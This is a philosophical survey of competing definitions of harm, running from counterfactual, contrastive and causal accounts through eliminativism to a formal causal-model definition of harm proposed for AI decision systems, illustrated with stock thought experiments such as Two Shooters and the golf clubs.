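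The main objection to contrastive accounts is that nearly every act is a harm relative to something and a benefit relative to something else. Immerman's examples are giving a needy person $100, which is a harm compared with giving $200, and murdering someone gruesomely, which is a benefit compared with murdering him more gruesomely. Northcott would say that only the salient contrast counts, but this brings back the question of how a conversation selects it. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that Norcross's difficulties in specifying the appropriate alternative are a reason to move to contrastivism. Contrastivism removes the need to specify one, but anyone applying Mill's principle must then decide which contrast justifies coercion. Choking Phil is a harm compared with leaving him alone and a benefit compared with dismembering him, so preventing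 it prevents a harm on the first contrast and a benefit on the second.

### Removing the intention

Hanna wants a verdict on Knight that doesn't depend on the conversational context. He keeps CCA for events that are not free acts, such as Batman's heart attack, and adds a separate rule for free acts. A free act harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act of that type.

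The result depends on which acts count as the same type. Hanna first considers classifying acts by the intentions behind them. Knight intends to hurt Phil, and if he had not tried to hurt him at all, Phil's W would have been 100. But Knight also intends to restrain himself, and if he had not restrained himself at all, Phil's W would have been 30. The choking would then be both a harm and a benefit. Hanna therefore uses only the agent's fundamental intentions, which are those we must mention to explain both what he did and what he would otherwise have done. Knight's intention to hurt Phil explains why he choked him, why he would otherwise have dismembered him, and why he did not restrain himself completely. So the baseline is 100 and the choking is a harm of 10.

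Hanna's rule gives the same verdicts as CCA on the golf clubs and the assassins. He defends the verdict on the golf clubs. In the assassins case, the second man would still have fired if the first had had no murderous intention. Hanna accepts this verdict too, and would count each shot as only a pro tanto harm.

Hanna considers a case in which Knight wants to steal Phil's savings and knows he will refrain only if he first kicks Phil, because the kick will make him feel sorry for Phil. The kick and the theft seem to have different fundamental intentions, so the rule seems to count the kick as a benefit. Hanna answers that the story can be understood in two ways. Knight may lack control over what he will do later, in which case the kick does benefit Phil, as it would if Knight were protecting him from another thief. Or Knight may be unwilling to spare the savings unless he gets to kick Phil.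 His fundamental intention is then to steal from Phil or kick him, and without that intention Phil would have been neither robbed nor kicked.

Johansson and Risberg's first counterexample changes Knight's motives. Knight could leave Phil alone, but he chokes him to ensure that nobody ever again speaks in an annoying voice. If Knight had not acted from that intention, he would have torn Phil's arms off to stop him from ever writing another boring paper. The baseline is now 30, so Hanna's rule implies that the choking benefits Phil. Knight's reason for a dismemberment he never carried out cannot plausibly make this difference.

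Hanna might say that Knight has one complex intention here too, perhaps to punish Phil for being tiresome. This is harder to say about Immerman's variant, in which Knight deludedly believes that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better. If he had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with the bat to help him, and Phil would have been even worse off. If "hurt him or help him" can be a fundamental intention, it is hard to think of two acts that could not share one.

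The other counterexample is worse for Hanna, because CCA gets it right. The Joker painfully shoots Batman in order to gain control of Gotham City. If he had not shot him, he would have tried to befriend him for the same purpose. But if he had not been trying to control the city at all, he would have shot Batman just as painfully to protect his reputation as a villain. With made-up figures:

| Situation | What the Joker does | Batman's W |
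|---|---|---|
| As things were | Shoots him to gain control of the city | 50 |
| Without the shot | Befriends him to gain control of the city | 100 |
| Without the intention to gain control | Shoots him to protect his reputation | 50 |

CCA compares the first two rows and gives a harm of 50, while Hanna's rule compares the first and last rows and gives none. Under Hanna's rule, Knight's act counts as harmful despite the act it preempted, but a preempted motive can now keep a harmful act from being counted as one.

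Treating acts and events separately also creates a problem. If Knight throws a chair at Phil, Hanna's rule covers the throw, but CCA covers the chair's flight. Suppose Knight never misses, so that if the chair had not flown, he would have dismembered Phil instead of throwing anything. Then the throw harms Phil, but the flight benefits him. Hanna replies that an expert controls the chair so closely that its flight is part of his act. This may be right about chairs, but the verdict on a flying object then depends on the thrower's skill.

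### Doing nothing

On Immerman's worse than nothing account, you harm someone just in case you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing at all. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone about his business with a W of 100, so the choking is a harm of 10. The account ignores motives and would-be acts, so changing Knight's motives or giving the Joker a reputation to protect doesn't affect this result.

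The same baseline handles the golf clubs case. If Batman keeps the clubs, Robin is at 60, where he would have been if Batman had done nothing, so Batman merely fails to benefit him. If Batman is instead persuaded by the Joker to give the Joker the clubs, a defender of CCA can't say that Batman has failed to act, since giving the clubs away is an act, but Immerman can still say that Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. His account also gives the right result for small kindnesses. If you cheer up a friend with a few kind words when you would otherwise have bought her lunch, CCA implies that the kind words harm her, while Immerman's account implies that they benefit her.

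In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman phrases the baseline as the agent doing nothing *to* the person, rather than doing nothing at all. These differ because Batman, for example, could be busy all day without doing anything to Robin.

In Two Shooters, the victim would still have died if the first assassin had not fired, so his shot is not a harm. Immerman discusses a similar case in which two rival gangsters have orders to kill the same politician. He defends the verdict by comparing the killer with someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver and into the path of another car, which kills her. He finds it hard to see how only one of the two could harm their victim. To explain why the victim of several attackers is still harmed, he asks what would have happened if none of them had acted. This is close to Feit's plural harm, and Immerman leaves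 open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful.

Immerman's account treats some serious wrongs as mere failures to benefit. If Bob adopts a dog and neglects it, he fails to benefit the dog but does not harm it, because neglecting a dog is a way of doing nothing to it. Immerman accepts this result but denies that it excuses Bob, because failing to benefit can be much worse than harming. Someone who lets a child drown behaves far worse than someone who accidentally treads on a stranger's foot. This is a reasonable reply about blame, but the account still implies that an owner who starves a dog through neglect does not harm it, so a law against harming animals would not cover the case.

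*Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023) grants that the account does better than CCA in some cases of preemption and omission, but argues that it goes wrong in other cases like them. A simpler objection, from Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, concerns people who do several things at once. Alexandra sings for Brianna, who enjoys it, and kicks her at the same time. Suppose that the song adds 20 to Brianna's well-being and the kick takes away 10:

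| | Brianna's W |
|---|---|
| Alexandra sings and kicks, as things were | 110 |
| Alexandra only sings | 120 |
| Alexandra does nothing to Brianna | 100 |

CCA implies that the kick harms Brianna by 10, because Alexandra would have gone on singing without it. On Immerman's account, the baseline is the last row, so the kick does not harm Brianna. If benefit is defined symmetrically to harm, the kick benefits her by 10.

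One possible repair is to remove only the act in question, keep everything else the agent actually does, and add nothing new. The baseline for the kick would then be the song alone, so the kick would be a harm. Knight would still harm Phil, because the baseline would include neither the choking nor the dismemberment. But the repair fails in a case of Thieme's, in which Al Capone shoots a rival while stepping on a detonator that blows the rival up. Either act alone would have killed the rival. If we remove only the shot, the rival still dies in the explosion, so the shot does no harm. Immerman's original rule removes everything the agent does, including the explosion, so the shot is a harm. The original rule therefore gives the right result for Capone but the wrong one for Alexandra, and the repair does the reverse.

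### Lives worth wanting

Capone's case comes from Thieme's *Noûs* paper, *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*. Thieme thinks CCA's mistake is to compare every act with its own absence. Fred Feldman had already noticed in 1991 that the verdict depends on how we describe what someone did. If Knight had not choked Phil, Knight would have dismembered him, but if Knight had not *attacked* Phil, he would have left him alone. So on CCA the attack is a harm and the choking is not. Immerman objects that we want to say the choking itself harms Phil. Thieme's account lets the choking inherit the harm from the attack, and adds a rule for deciding which description matters.

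His main example concerns a patient called Arya, who has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. The red drug A would cure her. The blue drug B would leave her with a life not worth living, and the blue drug C would leave her with an even worse one. She doesn't know this, and takes B because she likes blue. If she had not taken B, she would have taken C, so CCA implies that B benefits her. Thieme's account works in three steps:

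1. List the outcomes that the agent's available acts could bring about.
2. Divide them into lives that are close enough to the best to be worth wanting and lives that are not. A life belongs in the upper group if it is more similar to the best available life than to the worst. Similarity depends mostly on lifetime well-being, but also on such things as whether the person's fortunes rise or fall.
3. Find the two acts that correspond to the two groups. An act benefits the person if it is a way of doing the better of the two, and harms her if it is a way of doing the worse.

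For Arya, the upper group contains only the cure, and the two acts are taking the red drug and taking a blue one. Taking B is a way of taking a blue drug, so it harms her. If all the outcomes leave a person equally well off, no line divides them and the act is neutral for that person. Thieme calls the account "erotetic" (concerning questions) because drawing the line answers the question of whether the person's life is close enough to the best available to be worth wanting.

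Thieme divides outcomes into an upper and a lower group without considering what the agent would have done otherwise. In his version of the Knight case, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his career. She could have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead. The ruined career and the early death both involve a steep decline, so Thieme puts both in the lower group and concludes that the punch harms Jack. In Capone's case, the upper group contains only the outcome where he neither shoots his rival nor blows him up, so shooting him is a harm. In Two Shooters, each assassin's options all leave the victim equally badly off, so each shot is neutral. Thieme leaves cases with several agents for future work.

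The account ties harm closely to what a person has reason to choose for herself, which CCA does not do. But Thieme admits that the line is vague. If the second-best drug would give Arya a life barely worth living, he would still put it in the upper group, but he allows that someone with higher standards could reasonably disagree.

A bigger difficulty is that a mild injury can end up in the upper group. In one of Thieme's cases, an investor called Claire can hold her positions and stay rich, or buy into one of three companies. The first would cost her a little, and either of the others would leave her with a life not worth living. She buys into the first, and Thieme concludes that this benefits her overall, though holding would have been better. The same reasoning applies to Knight if leaving Phil alone has a value of 100, choking him 90 and dismembering him 30. Because 90 is much closer to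 100 than to 30, the choking goes in the upper group and benefits Phil, unless it resembles the dismemberment in other ways that outweigh this. With the permanent injuries of Norcross's original story, the choking might go in the lower group.

The worst outcome need not be one that the agent was inclined to bring about. Someone who deliberately treads on a stranger's toe on a station platform could also have pushed him under a train. A day with a sore toe is far more like an ordinary day than like death, so treading on his toe benefits the stranger. Similarly, keeping the golf clubs harms Robin if Batman can only keep them or give them away, but it probably benefits Robin if Batman could also have broken Robin's legs with one of them. Whenever the agent can affect how well a person's life goes, every complete course of action counts as either a harm or a benefit, so leaving someone alone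 can never be a mere failure to benefit. Thieme could exclude outlandish acts such as pushing the stranger under the train, but he would need a rule for doing so, and that rule would have to settle much of what the choice of a baseline settles in the other accounts.

### Can one baseline pass both tests?

The table gives each account's verdict on the three cases. For the contextualist accounts, "varies" means that it depends on the conversation.

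| Account | Baseline | One shot in Two Shooters | Choking Phil | Keeping the clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | What would have happened | No harm | Benefit | Harm |
| Any better alternative | The best available act | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Norcross | The act the conversation selects | No harm | Varies | Varies |
| Klocksiem | The world the context selects | Varies | Benefit, as the story is told | Varies |
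| Northcott | A named or salient contrast | Depends on the contrast | Depends on the contrast | Depends on the contrast |
| Hanna | No act from the same fundamental intention | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Immerman | Doing nothing | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Thieme | The other side of the line between lives | Neutral | Depends on the injuries | Harm, if giving them is the only other option |

Immerman's account is the only one that gives the popular verdict on both Knight and the clubs. This is an achievement because the account uses a single baseline and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It is less clear whether it solves the omission problem in general. Northcott's friend does nothing to the plants, just as Batman does nothing to Robin, yet Northcott thinks the friend has clearly harmed him. The obvious difference is that the friend had the job of watering the plants.

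We could instead compare an act with what others could legitimately expect of the agent. We expect Knight to leave Phil alone, the friend to water the plants and Bob to feed his dog, but we don't expect Batman to give away his golf clubs. On this baseline the choking, the dead plants and the starved dog are harms, and keeping the clubs is not. But the baseline makes harm depend on morality. It implies that justified self-defence and a falling boulder do no harm, because neither violates a legitimate expectation. The rule therefore passes both tests but fails others that CCA passes easily.

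Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if people had behaved as we expect doesn't solve the assassins case. If we change only the first assassin's behaviour, the second still fires, W stays at 40 and the first assassin's shot still isn't a harm. If we compare his shot with a world where everyone behaves as we expect, W is 100 and the shot is a harm. But that comparison also implies that a pickpocket working across the street when the assassins fire harms the victim by 60, as much as each assassin does, since he isn't behaving as we expect either and the victim is worse off than in the world where everyone does. The pickpocket never touched the victim's pocket.

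A baseline can't separate the assassin from the pickpocket, because it specifies only how the victim would have fared in some other situation. The two differ in what actually happened, since the assassin's bullet hit the victim and the pickpocket did nothing to him. Johansson and Risberg, whom Immerman quotes, suspect that preemption will defeat every choice of comparison and recommend giving up the counterfactual account. Immerman disagrees, and he has a good case on Knight.

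Thieme (2025) also argues, in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, that the leading accounts go wrong by holding fixed what the agent would otherwise freely have chosen, which is the feature of CCA that lets Knight's rage count in his favour. But he argues in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2025) that no version of the counterfactual account deals adequately with these cases. He thinks they show that grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case, matters to harm, and he defends a new account meant to explain its role.

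## Defining harm by causation instead of comparison

The assassin and the pickpocket differ in what they did to the victim, and causal accounts of harm build this difference into the definition. On these accounts, an event harms a person if and only if there is some state such that:

- the event causes her to be in that state, and
- the state is bad for her.

The pickpocket's theft did not cause the victim's death, so it fails the first condition. In Late Shooter, X's shot killed Z and Y's shot hit Z's dead body, so X harmed Z but Y did not.

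A causal account can still involve a comparison, but it compares the person's life with and without the state instead of with and without the event. In the model of Batman's heart attack, ignoring the pain, setting H to 0 leaves W at 40. If we set D to 0 instead, Batman still has the heart attack but does not die, and W rises to 100. The same approach works for Knight. Let I be 1 if Phil's throat is injured, so that I = K and W = 100 − 10I − 70M. If we set I to 0, Knight still chokes Phil and so does not dismember him, but Phil is unhurt.

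| Event | W as things were | W without the event | W without the state it caused | CCA | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman's heart attack | 40 | 40 | 100 | No harm | Harm of 60 |
| Knight chokes Phil | 90 | 30 | 100 | Benefit of 60 | Harm of 10 |
| Jim breaks an arm that Joe would have torn off | 90 | 60 | 100 | Benefit of 30 | Harm of 10 |

The move from event to state also attracts philosophers who work on creating people. Gardner (2014) imagines a woman, Barbara, who selects for poor health in having a child, Billy. His life is worth living, and he would not have existed if she had chosen otherwise, so he is no worse off than he would have been. CCA therefore implies that Barbara does not harm him. This is an example of the non-identity problem, which is also the starting point of Harman's *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004). If we remove only Billy's poor health,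 rather than Barbara's choice, we get a healthy Billy, so a causal account can imply that she harms him.

### What makes the state bad

Some philosophers hold that the state must be bad in itself. Elizabeth Harman's *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009) holds that causing someone pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm him. Because death is on this list, the cannonball does not change her verdict on the heart attack. Without death on the list, her account would face the problem of painless killing, which *What Is Harming?* avoids by also counting absences of good things as harms.

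Rabenberg discusses Hanser's case of a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. Average intelligence is not a bad state, but the injury plainly harms her. The case shows that Harman's list is incomplete, though it doesn't refute the list, which gives only a sufficient condition for harming. Adding "reduced intelligence" to the list would cover the case, but it would also bring in a comparison.

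Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, starts from the idea that preventing harm seems to matter more than providing equal or larger benefits. She identifies harm with conditions that clash severely with a person's will. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm, though he doubts that they have wills. He adds that someone who breaks the arm of a man too depressed to will anything still harms him. And a parent who orders a child out of the mud may put her in a state that clashes with her will without harming her.

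The second version uses the comparison in the table, which counts a state as bad for someone if she would have been better off not being in it. Johansson and Risberg call this the causal-counterfactual view and think it may be the most promising version. It gives the right result in the cases of the genius and the heart attack. Northcott's contrastive account is similar but more elaborate. The third version compares the person's state with her earlier one, so the genius's injury harms her because she used to be cleverer.

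### Whether each shot is a cause

If causing something just means passing the but-for test, none of these versions can count the heart attack as harmful, because it fails that test. Causal accounts therefore have an advantage over CCA in preemption cases only if they use a better theory of causation.

Yan Kai Zhou defends a version of the "worse than before" account in *What it means for an event to harm* without choosing a theory of causation. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causes and assumes only that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. This is enough to handle the heart attack case, because nobody thinks the cannonball killed Batman.

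A causal definition of harm is not enough to settle Two Shooters. If each shot causes the death, each assassin harms the victim by 60, though the victim loses only 60 in total. If the shots cause the death only together, neither assassin harms him alone, and we must again appeal to joint harm. Lewis had no firm opinion about which description is right. Formal tests for actual causation are meant to settle such cases, but someone who is unsure whether each assassin harms the victim may be just as unsure whether each shot killed him. Relying on common sense is also risky here, because the research Northcott draws on suggests that people's judgements about causes depend partly on what they think is normal or morally notable.

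### When the lesser damage averts a greater one

Preventing-worse cases are a problem for causal accounts even when nobody disputes the causation. Suppose a firefighter breaks an unconscious man's wrist while dragging him out of a burning car. The injury lowers his well-being from 100 to 90, and death would have lowered it to 40. The firefighter has caused him to be in a bad state, but hardly anyone would say that she harmed him overall. CCA also implies that she did not, since it counts the rescue as a benefit of 50.

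Zhou treats the causal account as a theory of pro tanto harm and thinks it is easy to build an account of overall harm from it. The obvious way is to add up all the good and bad that an act causes or prevents. The firefighter's act causes a broken wrist (−10) and prevents a death (+60), so it benefits the man by 50. But Jim's act causes a broken arm (−10) and prevents the loss of that arm (+40), so it benefits his victim by 30. CCA gives the same result, which the causal account was supposed to avoid. If we leave prevented damage out of the sum, Jim harms his victim by 10, but the firefighter also harms the man she rescues by 10.

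A causal account of overall harm needs a rule about which prevented damage to count. Counting only threats already under way would include the fire and exclude Joe, who had not started. But it would also include the cannonball, which was already in the air, so the heart attack would again come out harmless. We could instead ask whether the agent had a harmless option, as Johansson and Risberg do with Knight. This fits our reactions to the firefighter, who had no such option, and to Knight, who had one. But Jim had none either, unless he could have stopped Joe, and a heart attack has no options.

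Rabenberg's examples involve improvements instead of injuries. Suppose that a patient is 10 units below an acceptable level of health, and a doctor raises him to 5 below. He is still in a bad state, but the doctor has not harmed him. Harman replies that in such cases the doctor only keeps the patient out of a worse state and does not put him in a new one. Rabenberg then describes a magician who gives a new right arm to someone whose own was torn off. The new arm hurts when she raises it and often falls asleep. Having a mediocre arm is a new state, and the magician caused it. If the state is also bad in itself, Harman's view implies that the magician harms her.

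Johansson and Risberg raise a similar case, Many Friends, against the causal-counterfactual view. Batman has a disease that would leave him badly off, say at 20. A hundred fans are queuing to give him a pill, but only one will get to. Each of the first ninety-nine pills would raise him to 70, and the last fan's would raise him to 80. The first fan gives him her pill. In the nearest possibility where Batman is not at 70, he takes the last fan's pill and is at 80. The view therefore implies that being at 70 is a bad state and that the first fan harms him by curing him.

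This reasoning requires backtracking, because it assumes that if Batman had not been at 70, the first fan would not have given him her pill. Without backtracking, she would still have given it to him, but it would have failed and he would have been at 20, so she has not harmed him. Causal accounts already need the non-backtracking reading for Knight, because on a backtracking reading, if Phil's throat had been unhurt, that would have been because Knight dismembered him instead. The non-backtracking reading also gives the right result for the magician, whose spell would have failed and left the woman with no arm.

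Johansson and Risberg think it implausible that no version of Many Friends could make the backtracking claim true. They also warn that a strict ban on backtracking threatens the coherence of their omniscient being case, which favours causal accounts over CCA. This seems a small loss, since the heart attack case also favours causal accounts. They add that some of Gardner's own arguments rely on backtracking, and that they have other counterexamples that no single policy on backtracking can answer. Many Friends alone does not seem decisive, but the firefighter case is harder to explain away. If she had pulled the man out without breaking his wrist, he would have been better off, so no backtracking is needed to count her as harming him.

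### Worse off than before

Zhou's version, the historical-baseline account, implies that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before, so being worse off afterwards is not enough. The terminally ill patient in Norcross's example declines after his treatment, but the illness causes most of the decline, so the treatment harms him only to the extent that it adds suffering of its own.

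The causal account does well on the cases where the other baselines gave conflicting results. Knight leaves Phil worse off than before, while Robin is no worse off than before when Batman keeps the golf clubs. Alexandra's kick hurts Brianna regardless of what Alexandra is singing. The account can even count Bob's neglect of his dog as harm if neglect can cause the dog to starve, but a theory of causation then has to explain why other people's failure to feed the dog is not also a cause.

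The view that harm means becoming worse off than before has trouble with cases where someone is kept from getting better, such as a recovering child whose mother's drugs stop his recovery. A defender could reply that the child has lost the prospect of recovery he had before. But a prospect is valuable because of the future it leads to, so this reply seems to bring back the comparison with what would have happened. Death is also a problem for this view, because it isn't clear that a dead person has any level of well-being to compare with his earlier one.

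Unruh's hybrid account adds a second way to suffer harm. A person suffers harm if her well-being is negative or if she is worse off than before. The account therefore counts the drugged child as harmed if his illness makes his life bad at the time, but not if he is merely less happy than other children. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that the account also fails to count death as a harm and counts the end of a temporary benefit as one. Unruh answers both objections in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*.

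Unruh explains temporary benefits by comparing a pill that wears off with a pill that has two ingredients, one that raises Cesar's well-being to 10 and another that later lowers it to 1. The first ingredient benefits him, and the second harms him. Unruh thinks that whatever makes an ordinary pill wear off harms him in the same way as the second ingredient, but that this harm is normal and expected and does not wrong him. This answer is consistent, but it implies that people are harmed every time a painkiller wears off.

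The table shows how the three versions classify these cases before we consider anything the event prevents. We assume no backtracking.

| Case | Usual verdict | Bad in itself | Worse than without the state | Worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless heart attack, then cannonball | Harm | No harm, unless death is on the list | Harm | Depends on how the dead fare |
| The genius's brain injury | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
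| Drugging the recovering child | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Knight chokes Phil | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| The firefighter breaks a wrist | No overall harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| The magician's mediocre arm | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | Disputed | No harm | Harm | No harm |

### Losing a basic good

Matthew Hanser rejects all these versions because he thinks that suffering harm is undergoing an event, not being in a state. On his view, the event is losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one, and to harm someone is to cause her to undergo such an event. The genius is harmed because she loses much of her intelligence, even though she ends up no worse than average. The magician's client isn't harmed, because the client gains an arm and loses nothing. The drugged child is harmed because he is prevented from regaining his health.

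A critic can object that losing an arm is a harm only because it leaves the person with one arm, so the event-based view depends on a state-based one. Hanser's view also keeps some of the old difficulties. Whether golf clubs or a billionaire's thousand dollars matter depends on which goods are basic. And if someone else would have stopped the child's recovery anyway, it is unclear whether the mother prevented it, just as it was unclear whether the fielder prevented the baseball from hitting the astronauts.

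### Adversely affecting someone's well-being

In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone just is to adversely affect her well-being, and to benefit her is to positively affect it. They think the counterfactual comparative account (CCA) and the causal account both start from this idea but mistakenly replace "adversely affect" with something else.

They support the proposal with examples other than harm to people. A stock market crash can affect an economy badly even if some other event would otherwise have done at least as much damage, so the relation is not simply counterfactual. A mediocre performance can lower the aesthetic value of a poetry reading without causing the decrease, because that value partly consists in the performance. So the relation isn't always causal either.

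Johansson and Risberg use the same point against every causal account. Suppose that the stimulation of Batman's C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, grounds his pain, meaning that the pain is based on it, but doesn't cause the pain. The stimulation seems to harm him even though it causes nothing. Pitcovski also says that the causation-based account has trouble with events that constitute a harm instead of causing it. A defender could say that an event harms someone if it either causes or grounds a bad state. Johansson and Risberg reply that this doesn't explain what causing and grounding have in common, whereas their analysis does, because both are ways of adversely affecting well-being. The example seems a less serious problem than the firefighter, since it depends on a contested view of the mind and few disputed cases of harm have this structure.

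On their analysis, the Joker harms Batman by spraying tear gas in one of his eyes, even if he would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman benefits Robin by giving him very good golf clubs, even if he would otherwise have given him better ones. Both verdicts are plausible, but they follow only because we already judge that the Joker's act had a bad effect and Batman's gift a good one.

Johansson and Risberg anticipate the objection that their analysis merely restates the question. They argue that if "negatively affects" and "harms" mean the same thing, this counts in favour of the analysis. They also argue that the meanings differ, since a bad revision can negatively affect a poem, but nobody can harm a poem. They say the analysis is not trivial, because it implies that CCA and the causal account are false, but they concede that it is less informative than its rivals. They suspect that no single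 principle explains why an event adversely affects someone, and that causal, counterfactual and other facts each explain this in different cases.

Those who analyze harming someone as adversely affecting them consider it a virtue that unclear cases of harm stay unclear. Suppose that the Riddler says nothing in reply to the Joker, and that any other response would have annoyed the Joker just as much. It's hard to say whether the Riddler's silence harms the Joker, and equally hard to say whether it adversely affects him. This is a good reason to think that the analysis captures what we mean by harm. Zhou, in a survey of the concept, also reports significant disagreement about what counts as harm. But the analysis only rewords the question of whether each assassin harms the victim as whether each adversely affects the victim.

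The analysis also doesn't determine how large a harm is. The Joker's act makes Batman worse off by one stinging eye compared with being left alone, and better off by one compared with what the Joker would otherwise have done. To say that the harm is 10 and not −10, we have to choose between these comparisons, which was the original problem. Johansson and Risberg explain convincingly why no simple comparison or causal condition matches our judgements, but their account seems more like a description of what a theory of harm should capture than a theory that decides hard cases.

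### Doing without the concept

Bradley draws a more radical conclusion from the failure of the existing theories. He calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and says that we should abandon it, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. Johansson and Risberg take him to mean that we should state our reasons to avoid hurting people without using the word "harm", not that we have no such reasons.

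They make two good replies. First, the failure of every theory so far does not show that the notion of harm is a jumble. Bradley uses the golf clubs case to object that CCA counts too many things as harms, and adding conditions joined by "or" would only make it count more. Second, if moralizing distorts our judgements about harm, as Bradley suspects, a theorist can discount the distorted judgements, which makes a tidy theory easier to defend. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) also takes up the debate Bradley started.

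If the concept of harm were replaced, Mill's principle could become a list of things the state may use force to prevent, such as killing, injury and theft. The Hippocratic injunction could become a rule against causing pain or disability unless the patient is better off for it.

The backup cases would still be a problem, however. A rule against leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been permits each assassin in Two Shooters to fire, while a rule against causing death forbids both from firing only if each shot is a cause of the death. In Late Shooter, a court that never used the word "harm" would still have to decide whether X owes Z's family compensation for the death he caused, or owes nothing because Y would have killed Z anyway.

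## Harm measured along chosen causal paths

A program that recommends drugs or manages someone's savings can take harm into account only if it can calculate harm. Richens and colleagues set out to define harm as a quantity that can be calculated, starting from CCA. Their definition covers both how much harm an action did, given what happened, and how much harm to expect from an action before anyone takes it.

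### Harm relative to a default action

In their model, an agent takes an action A, which affects an outcome Y. Everything relevant that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's age, belongs to the context X. A utility function U gives the person's well-being, as W has done so far. CCA compares an action with its absence, but Richens and colleagues compare it with a default action, which the modeller has to name. They write the default as ā. If the agent did a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

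h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum covers every possible outcome y*. The terms mean the following:

- Y(ā) is the outcome that would have occurred if the agent had taken the default action. We find it by setting A to ā, as we did with the swerving car.
- P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that this outcome would have been y*, given what the agent did, the context and what actually happened.
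- U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) is how much better off the person would have been with y*.
- max{0, …} turns negative numbers into 0, so the sum ignores outcomes that would have left the person worse off. A matching formula for benefit counts only those.

If chance plays no part, only one outcome y* is possible and the sum has a single term. With "the car drives straight on" as the default, the swerve harms the cyclist by 90 − 50 = 40, as it does on CCA.

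Chance does play a part in their main example. Without treatment, half of the patients with a certain disease die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, whose disease runs its course. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. In the causal model, three independent hidden factors settle each patient's fate: whether she is robust enough to survive untreated (50% are), whether she is resistant to treatment 1 (40%) and whether she is allergic to treatment 2 (20%). For every 100 patients, this gives on average:

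| | Survive | Die, but would have lived untreated | Live, but would have died untreated | Extra survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

Suppose that survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment. If a patient dies after treatment 2, she must have been allergic, but we learn nothing about whether she was robust. The probability that she would have survived untreated is still 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. If a patient dies after treatment 1, she must have been resistant to it and not robust. She would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. Averaged over all patients, the expected harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1.

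Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that cares only about expected utility has no reason to prefer either. They say doctors systematically favour treatment 1, and they build a "harm-penalised utility" that lets an agent share this preference.

A clinical trial cannot fill in the middle columns of the table, because nobody can both take a drug and go without it. The survival rates alone show only that, for every 100 patients treated, neither treatment kills more than 20 who would otherwise have lived. The figures of 0 and 10 depend on the causal model, and an AI system has to rely on whatever model it has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the agent's internal model to calculate the expected harm of a decision relative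 to a baseline decision.

### Choosing the default

In one version of the golf clubs case, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs that he would have liked. Richens and colleagues take not giving them as the default, since she has no obligation to give them to him. Her action is the same as the default, so the two utilities are equal and the harm is 0, however much Bob values the clubs. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is handing them over. With a utility of 1 for having the clubs and 0 for not having them, she harms him by 1 if she keeps them.

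They apply the same method to two medical cases. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 gives a patient nothing, and the patient dies. A passing bystander with no duty of care also gives nothing to a patient, who also dies. The bystander does no harm because his default is no treatment. The doctor does harm because her default is treatment 1. With the figures above, that harm is 0.6, because the patient's death shows that she was not robust, and treatment 1 saves 60% of such patients.

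These defaults follow what people may legitimately expect of the agent, but Richens and colleagues don't make this a rule. If a doctor follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, Richens and colleagues still use no treatment as the default, because they take the question to be about the drug itself. They compare the choice to deciding whether to test a new drug against a placebo or an existing drug in a trial.

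The definition can give the popular verdict on the golf clubs only because someone has already decided that Robin had no claim to them. The formula would work equally well with the opposite default. It still improves on CCA in one respect, because two people who disagree about Batman can see that they disagree about the default, not about what happened.

### Alice, Eve and the stolen clubs

Choosing a different default for the agent doesn't remove a backup cause. In another of their cases, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. If she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let A be 1 if Alice robs him, E be 1 if Eve does, and G be 1 if Bob still has his clubs:

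- E = 1 − A
- G = 1 − (A or E)
- U = G

Alice robbed Bob, so A = 1, E = 0 and G = 0. The default action is not robbing him, so we set A to 0, which makes E = 1 and leaves G = 0. Bob's utility is 0 either way, so the harm is 0, as it is under CCA. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, point out that when no chance is involved, the basic definition amounts to a but-for comparison with a default action, so it fails wherever the but-for test does.

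Richens and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of Alice's act. It causes Bob to lose his clubs, but it also causes Eve not to rob him, which spares him an equal loss, so the two effects cancel out. When we say that Alice harmed Bob, they argue, we mean the effect of her act on Bob apart from its effect on Eve. They therefore measure only the harm caused along chosen causal paths.

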